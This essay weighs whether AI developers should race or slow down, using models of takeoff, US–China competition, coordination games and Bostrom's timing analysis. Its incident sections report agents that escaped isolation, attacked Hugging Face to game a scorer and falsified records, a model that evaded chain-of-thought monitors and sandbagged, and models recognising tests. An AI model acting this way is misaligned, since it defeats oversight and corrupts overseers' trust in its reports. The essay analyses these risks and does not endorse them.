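Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would reproduce the 18-month takeoff and 75% risk he started from. Those figures are assumptions, and only the differences between the rows are results. A third lab adds 22 points of risk and a fourth adds 6. Safety research doesn't shrink in this model, so the added risk comes entirely from lost time. Anyone using these numbers in the equation must avoid counting them under both e and the speed-up.

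Most of the pressure to race comes from the prize for arriving first. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes 33 times as much hazard as the industry as a whole would require, partly because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard its research adds. But conscientious developers can still race dangerously if each badly wants to win. Even if every lab counted all the hazard it adds, the risk would still be 33%, because they would still be competing to arrive first.

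A company already in the race doesn't add another lab by speeding up, so it needs to know how its rivals will respond. In Gan's model, when one of several equal labs speeds up or slows down slightly, its rivals do the same if the prize is large compared with each lab's ordinary business, and the opposite if it is small. With two labs, the rival always does the same. With three, rivals do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times the ordinary business, and with four, more than eight times. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times the ordinary business, so with three labs a small change in one lab's pace has no effect on its rivals.

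The direction of the race effect therefore depends on how much of the industry's value goes to whoever arrives first, which nobody knows yet. Not knowing e doesn't justify assuming it is zero, as a defender of acceleration might, or large, as a critic might.

The model also gives a reason to expect less benefit from the race to the top. Suppose a company's example makes safety research a quarter more productive at every lab. If the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they now find speed less dangerous, so they go faster, and the risk falls only to 66%.

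### The race with China

American arguments for speed are often about China. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He thinks projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take alignment risks that American companies avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, in his view, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

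President Trump opposed slowing down altogether. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he said that "whoever wins AI wins".

In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) tried to put numbers on the argument. Extinction was given a value of 0, and a future in which an international project builds transformative AI was given a value of 1. These values and the other inputs were guesses.

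| Who builds transformative AI | Risk of extinction | Value if it goes well |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international project | 2% | 1 |

Racing came out at 0.754 and not racing at 0.722. If the United States instead put its effort into an international project, the project would need about a 12% chance of success to match racing. A 10% chance fell just short, and a 20% chance was enough to beat it.

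The difference between 0.754 and 0.722 is small and depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that China is certain to build the technology if the United States doesn't race. But a country can go slower without giving up, and its rival may slow down too. If the United States still got there first just a quarter of the time without a race, at the same 10% risk, not racing would be at least as good.

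The other assumption is that the risk is low. The inputs don't reflect niplav's own estimate of about 55%. Someone who thought the risk was 60% with a race and 45% without would get 0.35 for racing and 0.47 for not racing.

A third feature makes racing look worse. The program draws the American and Chinese dates independently, so a one-year lead makes little difference, and the United States wins only about 53% of the races. niplav mentions this flaw. If the United States won 90% of them, racing would be worth 0.83, and an international project would need a 43% chance of success to match it.

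Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead in benchmark scores without leading in cyber defence, robotics or manufacturing, and having a slightly better model doesn't give it more drones. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that it will obey whichever state builds it. The Future of Life Institute similarly argues that racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it has built.

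Bauschard also worries that a large American lead might itself be dangerous. He cites a warning in a 2025 report that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. This danger would come from competition between states, and faster progress by American companies would increase it even if their systems were perfectly safe.

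It isn't clear how close the race is. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, while Kumari reports that Chinese developers are getting more out of limited hardware and that their models cost much less to use. An article in Lawfare argues that two countries should race less when they are nearly level, although people usually take a close race as a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues' model also gives a reason for caution, since the leader in it takes the most risk when its lead is small.

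A country can also protect its lead without its AI companies speeding up. Amodei wants tighter controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against smuggling and theft. He believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. If he is right, democracies could gain time for safety work.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

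If the AI race were a prisoner's dilemma, each side's best choice would be to build AI, whatever the other did. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues that this holds only when the risk of catastrophe is low.

There are two players, and each can build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds it, nothing happens. If one builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses the same amount. If control fails, both lose D. Call the probability of failure q. When the other side is building, pausing is always a mistake in this model, because the danger is the same and the side that pauses gives up its chance to win. When the other side is pausing, building pays only if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

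(1 − q)·W > q·D

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the expected loss from catastrophe equals the expected gain from winning when the risk is 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that risk and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to pause as long as the other does, so a joint pause is stable even though pausing alone is a mistake.

Each side still has to trust the other to pause. With the same values, a player that puts the risk at 12% should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that the other side will too. That threshold falls to 44% at a risk of 20%, and to 26% at a risk of 30%. Better ways to check what rivals are doing therefore matter most when leaders are only moderately worried.

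The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a treaty would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it is so easy and tempting. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the speed of AI development is much harder to agree on than a ban on certain dangerous uses, since the incentive to cheat could be enormous. In this model, however, the temptation depends on how risky leaders think superintelligence is. A leader who is confident of controlling it has a strong incentive to cheat, while one who expects a 30% chance of catastrophe would mainly be endangering himself by cheating. The post notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but outsiders can't easily tell how seriously he takes it.

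One commenter objected that winning may be worth more to a leader than the post assumes, since superintelligence might save people now alive from dying of old age. If so, the risk would have to be higher before a joint pause became stable. The teacher adds that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, each side would do better to pause at high enough risk, even if the other builds.

Among companies, too, slowing together reduces risk far more than slowing alone. If one of Gan's three racing labs adopted the slow pace of the common rule and the other two didn't change theirs, the risk would fall from 75% to about 61%. Gan finds that the others would slow down part of the way, so the real benefit would be somewhat larger, but still far smaller than if all three followed the rule, when the risk is 6%. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding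 up again. A rule that binds everyone lets a company be careful without losing its place. Dziuda and her colleagues think this may explain why AI leaders ask for regulation while they invest billions in going faster.

Even if all the American companies join a slowdown, the United States is still slowing down alone, and the delay uses up the companies' lead of about seven months over Chinese developers. Under Gan's assumptions, even a full year's delay only lowers the risk to 47%, so the companies could make a worthwhile difference within Amodei's limit but would need China's cooperation to get close to 6%.

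Competing firms may sometimes be able to slow down together without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and whenever the better of the two systems is ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they pace themselves, and the leader stops to wait for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A company known to be careful could then help by making restraint the expected behaviour, and a company known for racing could do the reverse.

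Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their progress. A firm that keeps new capabilities secret until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore want companies to be open about their internal systems. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, knowing about rivals makes matters worse, because teams choose only once and can use what they know only to judge how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react. Their model is more realistic, since AI companies release several models a year and can change their plans in between. It also makes Anthropic's four-month delay of its Mythos-class models look less favourable. Holding back a dangerous model may protect the public, but rivals can't tell whether the company is waiting or pulling ahead unless they know what it has and how it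 is using it.

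## How well the risks are understood

The worked example used one number for the risk gap and one for the cost of a lost year, although nobody knows either. The calculation can still be useful, because an expected value requires only the average of the possible numbers. But an average can hide the difference between situations where going faster helps and situations where it does great harm. A company then needs to find out in time which situation it is in.

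### Easy, hard or impossible

In *Core views*, Anthropic described three scenarios, according to how difficult it is to build advanced AI that is safe.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely good enough. The main remaining dangers are misuse and disruption from automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic wrote that the stakes of anything it does would then be much lower. Acceleration by a careful developer matters little in this scenario, because having less time to prepare would do almost no harm and even a careless rival's system would probably be safe.

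In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic distinguished "medium-easy" cases, where developers can keep improving methods like Constitutional AI, from "medium-hard" ones, where interpretability research seems most promising. Acceleration can help in medium-easy cases, because a diligent company may succeed where a careless one fails. It is more likely to do harm in medium-hard cases, where even a diligent company needs years of research.

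In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. A careful developer's system would be as deadly as a careless one's. The only remedy is for the world to find this out and stop, and acceleration would be disastrous because it leaves less time to do so.

The table applies the worked example's three-month speed-up and five-point gain in leadership to invented numbers for each scenario. The risk gap is 30 points in the intermediate scenario and zero in the others. A lost year adds 2 points of risk in the intermediate scenario, and 10 in the pessimistic one because the world has less time to discover the danger.

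| Scenario | Probability | Lost preparation | Benefit of leadership | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 50% | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Pessimistic | 20% | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Weighted average | | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

The average is exactly the break-even case from the worked example, where the gap is 15 points and losing a year adds 3 points of risk. If the pessimistic scenario is 10 points more likely and the optimistic one 10 points less, the speed-up adds 0.25 points of risk. Someone who hopes alignment will turn out to be easy has a reason to worry less about acceleration, but the optimistic scenario doesn't support the claim that acceleration makes catastrophe less likely.

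### Telling the scenarios apart

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It expected to produce models that seem aligned even in very hard tests. Such a model might be safe, or it might be pretending to be. Anthropic thought telling the two apart was nearly impossible without interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it.

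Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing the company's tests in the optimistic scenario, 50% in the intermediate one, and 90% in the pessimistic one, where it hides its faults well. A pass raises the probability of the optimistic scenario from 30% to 40%, but it also raises that of the pessimistic scenario from 20% to 25%. The three-month speed-up now adds about 0.3 percentage points of risk, even though the model passed. With these numbers, a pass supports going faster only if a model is less likely to pass in the pessimistic scenario than in the intermediate one.

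Models can already recognise some tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may do so more consistently than researchers believe, and has no perfect way to measure this. A model might also deliberately do badly ("sandbag") when researchers test it for dangerous abilities.

In 2023, Anthropic said what it would do depending on how hard alignment proved to be. If it proved easy, Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with the structural risks of AI. In the intermediate scenario, it would find safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and "sound the alarm". In a near-pessimistic scenario, it thought the world might focus on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

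In 2023, Anthropic said developers should always assume they may be in the pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't, because the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping. A company can be cautious under either rule, but if the evidence stays ambiguous, the 2023 rule favours restraint while the 2026 statement lets the company carry on.

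### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face.

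Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

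This fits the intermediate scenario best. It is hard to reconcile with the optimistic scenario, in which existing methods are largely sufficient, and it is only weak evidence for the pessimistic one, because the agents left a huge record and investigators could read much of their reasoning.

In the illustration, a failed test raises the probability of the intermediate scenario to 88%, and the careful company's speed-up then lowers the risk by 0.7 points. But such a failure also suggests there is more work to do than people thought, which weakens the apparent case for speeding up after an alarming incident. If losing a year of preparation adds 6 points to the risk in the intermediate scenario instead of 2, this cancels the whole benefit of leadership there, and the speed-up slightly raises the risk overall.

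The investigators also couldn't determine why the agents behaved this way. They had six days at OpenAI, and earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause, work that could take weeks or months. The problem may be easy to fix if a few badly designed exercises taught the agents to cheat, but it is much harder if any training that rewards persistence has this effect.

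Anthropic's incidents show how late a developer can learn of a problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found its first three break-ins by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but that the search missed some. In August it found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January, and by then it had released several stronger models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude did much of the checking, and Anthropic told investors that models assessing other models had also misbehaved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

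Even the interpretation of these incidents changed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin complains that the company wrote to Congress blaming misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Investigators learned so much about the July attack partly because the agents wrote out their reasoning. Developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, but such monitoring is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that the company's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

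Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI asked for evasion, so they concern what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

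OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitors catch. If they caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour. Nobody has shown that detection fell by that much, but a fall in monitorability makes the lower count weaker evidence of better alignment.

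Competition could make models' reasoning even harder to read. OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the method and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. A safety-focused developer that adopts a less readable design to keep up would lose some of the knowledge it joined the frontier to gain.

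### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from its own models in words since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky was one of the four who wrote it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low".

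Three weeks later, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The August assessment also covered stronger models, including the unreleased Model 2, so part of the change may be due to the models rather than to what Anthropic had learned.

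The words don't correspond to published probabilities, so nobody can put the change into the equation. The structure of the argument behind them is more informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company was "very unlikely". It based this on four weaker claims that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of these particular models, and alignment tests. Four weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are largely independent, but to much less if one mistake, such as underestimating how often models recognise tests, affects several of them. The report listed that mistake as a limitation, along with the chance that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

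Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its automated filters.

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the low ratings but not always with the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The misalignment rating received a less thorough check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own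 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but redacted nothing.

A run of models without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each new model has either a 1% or a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and both figures are equally plausible at first. After five models without one, the probability that the chance is 10% falls only from 50% to 38%. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that capabilities are improving faster than alignment, so the next model can be more dangerous even if no earlier model has caused a catastrophe.

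### The most optimistic developer acts

When several developers judge the risks separately and any one of them can take a step that affects everyone, their mistakes don't average out. Whether the step is taken depends on the developer with the most favourable view of it, who is also likely to be the most mistaken if the step is harmful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

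Suppose five developers are each considering a step that would add 1 point of risk. Each estimates the change in risk with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 2 points, and acts if it thinks the step lowers the risk. A single developer would mistakenly act 31% of the time, but at least one of the five would do so 84% of the time. On average, the most optimistic developer believes that the step lowers the risk by 1.3 points.

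| Rule | Chance that someone acts when the step adds 1 point | Chance that someone acts when it removes 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One developer uses its own estimate | 31% | 69% |
| Each of five uses its own estimate | 84% | Over 99% |
| Each of five acts only if it expects a fall of at least 1.9 points | 31% | 85% |
| Five pool their estimates and follow the average | 13% | 87% |

A developer can correct for the curse on its own by requiring a larger benefit before it acts, but pooling estimates with other developers works better. Competitors can't easily share everything they know, although an outside evaluator with access to several of them could compare their estimates. Because developers read the same research, their errors are not fully independent, which weakens the curse but also makes pooling less helpful.

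The unilateralist's curse can apply to a careful developer as well as to its rivals, because a company that has decided to accelerate is, by that fact, among the more optimistic members of the group. It should at least check whether its own estimate of the risk is mistaken. A defender of the company can reply that some optimist will build dangerous AI whatever everyone else does, so a careful company should try to get there first. This is a good reply if the company's restraint would change nothing.

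### Founders who think they are safest

A similar selection takes place before a company exists, because people who think they would be no safer than the existing developers have little reason to found a safety-focused competitor.

Suppose many potential founders would all be exactly as safe as the incumbents. Each misjudges the risk gap by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and founds a company only if they believe it would be at least 10 points safer, the break-even figure in the worked example. About 16% of them go ahead. On average, those who do believe they are 15 points safer, which is the gap the worked example assumed, although the true gap is zero.

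Real founders do differ, and if true gaps also vary, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, a founder who estimates a gap of 15 should expect a true gap of about 3. Evidence from outside the company, such as its record and independent ratings, deserves more weight than the founder's own view because it doesn't go through this filter. In 2023, Anthropic conceded the related point that its work on AI might have biased its expectation of rapid progress.

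When the employees who worry most about AI risk resign, as many did at OpenAI, the remaining staff are more optimistic on average, even if none of them has changed their mind.

### When safety research reassures too much

Safety research can make a dangerous system look good enough to release, even though safety-focused developers expect their research to make AI safer for everyone. For example, a household robot that sometimes injures people won't sell. If researchers fix the faults that cause the obvious accidents, the manufacturer can sell the robot widely, along with any deeper fault that nobody has noticed.

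Suppose a system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed, and its visible problems keep the chance of deployment down to 30%. The total risk is 9%. Research then removes the visible problems and lowers the chance of catastrophe if deployed to 20%, but raises the chance of deployment to 90%. The total risk doubles to 18%. To keep the total risk from rising, the research would have had to lower the chance of catastrophe if deployed to 10%.

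Much depends on whether visible problems deter developers. If the system had a 90% chance of deployment anyway, the same research would lower the total risk from 27% to 18%. Visible problems did deter at least one developer in 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed internal tests, so the argument can't be dismissed on the grounds that companies release everything regardless.

The value of safety research also depends on how harm changes with alignment. If each small improvement in alignment reduces harm, nearly all safety research helps. But if a system is either safe or fatal, research that only partly solves the problem may make people more confident without making the system safer.

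Another reply is that some research exposes danger instead of removing its symptoms. Anthropic divides its safety work roughly this way. Its work on alignment capabilities, including RLHF, makes models behave better and often makes them more useful. Its work on alignment science tests whether models are really aligned and looks for flaws in the methods. Anthropic wrote that if alignment is nearly impossible, people would need alignment science to build a strong case for halting development. The worry about reassurance applies mostly to work on alignment capabilities.

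Good safety research can backfire if only careful companies use it, because new safeguards slow them down and a less careful company may take the lead. Safety research and binding rules are therefore more valuable together than separately.

### Waiting for information, or building to get it

A company benefits from learning which scenario it is in before deciding whether to speed up. In the table of scenarios, speeding up without knowing this leaves the average risk unchanged. If the company could find out first, it would speed up only in the intermediate scenario and lower the average risk by 0.5 points. Even if waiting meant losing the opportunity half the time, it would still lower the risk by 0.25 points. With the imperfect test described earlier, the company would lower the risk by only 0.2 points, because passing the test doesn't distinguish the best scenario from the worst.

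Defenders of building frontier models reply that researchers would learn little by waiting, because stronger models have problems that weaker ones don't. Researchers can study some of these problems without stronger models. In 2023, Anthropic planned to deliberately train deception and similar traits into small models, which are too weak to do serious harm, and to measure how those traits change with model size. If the traits change gradually, this could give warning before anyone builds a dangerous model, but it might not if they change suddenly, a possibility Anthropic acknowledged in its August report.

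Suppose the pessimistic scenario has a 20% probability, and the world would stop building if it recognised that the scenario was true. If it is true, a year spent studying existing models would reveal it 30% of the time, and building the next model would reveal it 50% of the time. Building immediately would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, minus any danger the new model adds. Studying first, and building only if the study doesn't reveal the scenario, would reduce the risk by 13 points, minus the same danger in the cases where the model is still built. Building immediately makes sense mainly if study would reveal almost nothing, or if a rival will build in the meantime. If a rival builds anyway and lets outsiders investigate, as OpenAI did after the July attack, a careful company can learn from the result without building the model itself.

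Employees, customers and investors make it harder every year for a company to stop, which weakens the argument that it is sensible to start now because a company can always stop later. Anthropic responded to its own bad news in August by suspending some cyber evaluations and riskier training environments and deciding not to release Model 2, but Axios reports that it wasn't slowing development broadly. It later delayed pretraining as a precaution, not in response to any such news.

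Information lowers the risk only if some possible result would change what the developer does. A developer can make its willingness to change course credible by saying in advance which result would make it stop. Amodei's promise to stop doesn't specify such a result.

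## What earlier arrival is worth

In the equation, the only effect of transformative AI arriving earlier is less time to prepare. But AI that arrives a month sooner might also cure diseases a month sooner, and about 170,000 people die every day. How much weight this benefit deserves depends mostly on whether one counts only people alive now or everyone who might ever live.

### If future generations count fully

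Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument for patience in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). At best, faster technology saves billions of lives, but extinction would prevent people from spreading through space, which Bostrom estimated could support far more than 10^23 lives.

Suppose the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A year's delay then loses a billionth of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion makes up for that loss, and lowering it by one percentage point makes up for ten million years of delay. Even if the future would last only a million years, lowering the risk by one percentage point makes up for 10,000 years of delay.

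Anyone who accepts this can use the equation as it stands, because the benefits of speed are far too small to change the result. Acceleration that lowers the risk would still be justified on these terms. In the favourable version of the worked example, the company's speed-up lowers it by 0.25 points. But the company can't appeal to medical cures to justify speed that raises the risk.

### If only living people count

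In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in practically every field, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, the world launches superintelligence now or never. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and therefore a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

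(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If people could expect only 60 more years of life with superintelligence, compared with 40 without it, the threshold would be 33%. Never building superintelligence is also a poor alternative to compare against, since most people who want to slow AI down would like to have its benefits eventually.

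Bostrom therefore adds time. In his next model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year until the launch, while safety research reduces the risk of the launch by a fixed percentage each year. The best moment comes when another year of waiting would lose as much expected life through ordinary deaths as it would gain through safety. The best wait in years is

t = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

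Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If t comes out negative, waiting doesn't pay at all. The formula gives these results:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
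| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, a long delay is worthwhile only if the initial risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research is very fast, a long delay is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, people go on dying while the risk barely falls. Under the model, immediate deployment is better even at a 50% risk of killing everyone if research would reduce that risk by only 1% a year.

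Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years further in the future, which he represents with a 3% annual discount. Life after a successful launch may be twice as good. And extra years may matter less to someone who already expects many, which is why few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He models this by making the value of x years, after the other two adjustments, proportional to x^0.74. The table adds the complications one at a time, assuming risk falls by 10% a year.

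| Version of the model | Best wait at 20% initial risk | Best wait at 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With a better life afterwards as well | No wait | 6.7 years |
| With diminishing value as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future and valuing each extra year of life less than the last both favour waiting, because they reduce the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. A higher quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner.

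### Putting the benefit into the equation

A company that is thinking of going three months faster needs to know what three months are worth. Let b be the extra risk that people now alive should accept to have AI a year sooner. In Bostrom's timing model, with p as the risk,

b = m₀(1 − p) − m₁

In the worked example, the total risk starts at 27%, which makes b about 1.75 percentage points a year. In the favourable version, losing a year of preparation adds 2 points to the risk, so for living people, the benefit of earlier cures nearly offsets the added risk.

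This overstates the benefit of speed, though. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.8% of eight billion, compared with 2.5% in the model. The model's constant death rate gives the right average lifespan but ignores that most people who die in a given year are old. At the actual death rate, b is only about 0.5 points. The next table adds the benefit of three months to the three cases of the worked example.

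| Case | Change in risk alone | With b at 1.75 points | With b at 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost year costs 2 points | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.38 |
| Lost year costs 5 points | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.38 |
| Lost year costs 2 points, and rivals cut safety | +0.25 | −0.19 | +0.13 |

With Bostrom's death rate, the benefit reverses the third case and almost reverses the second. With the actual rate, it reverses neither.

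Both columns assume that everyone gets the new medicine. If only half of humanity did, b would roughly halve. The columns also treat death as the worst outcome, but several of Bostrom's readers thought a near miss at alignment might instead leave most people at the mercy of whoever controlled the AI. However, Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher risk of misalignment than of extinction.

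### Fast, then slow

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before AGI exists from the time after. Before AGI, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and they make moderate progress. Once they can study AGI itself, he expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress then returns to its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

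Suppose the finished system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and three months of work on it would halve that risk. In Bostrom's timing model, the three-month delay harms living people about as much as an extra half a percentage point of risk would, but it lowers the risk by ten points. If further research then reduces the remaining risk by only 1% a year, another year of delay lowers it by 0.1 points and does as much harm as adding about 2.2 points, so the pause should end.

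In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some, hurrying beforehand also makes sense, to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan's takeoff model favoured an early pause, mainly because each step towards stronger AI was already dangerous. Bostrom puts all the danger into a single launch, which makes hurrying towards it look safer.

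The advice works only if somebody stops at the right moment. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the front-runner to pause until its lead runs out, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he acknowledges that today's leads are too short to allow much of a pause. He also works out a version with safety tests, in which the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it fails.

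If medicine improved without superintelligence, it would be best to wait longer for safer AI. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that slow ageing by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would today. One reader objected that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The objection is reasonable, since AI well short of superintelligence might help to develop such treatments, although Bostrom expects clinical trials and manufacturing to keep the effect slow.

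Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. They exclude future generations, which he leaves for later work, and they assume one person can set the launch date. Real attempts at a pause could push development towards less careful countries or the military, or could become a permanent ban. He has also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture.

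### Would an AI civilisation be a loss?

One advocate of faster AI argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that we can't dismiss these numbers by appealing to "Astronomical Waste". An asteroid that killed everybody would leave an empty planet, but AI systems that killed everybody would still be there and could build their own civilisation. Utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it, so they have no automatic reason to prefer a human civilisation. The advocate concludes that the usual case for delay depends on loyalty to the human species, which isn't a utilitarian premise. That leaves the danger to the eight billion people now alive, who also stand to gain from AI.

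The advocate accepts that a utilitarian could still defend delay by showing that AI systems wouldn't be conscious, or would care less about wellbeing, but has found little work that tries to show either. Some readers readily admitted that they prefer a human future. Others replied that AI systems probably won't value what people value, so the universe they build will be worse by human standards. The advocate answered that nobody knows, and that it could just as easily be better.

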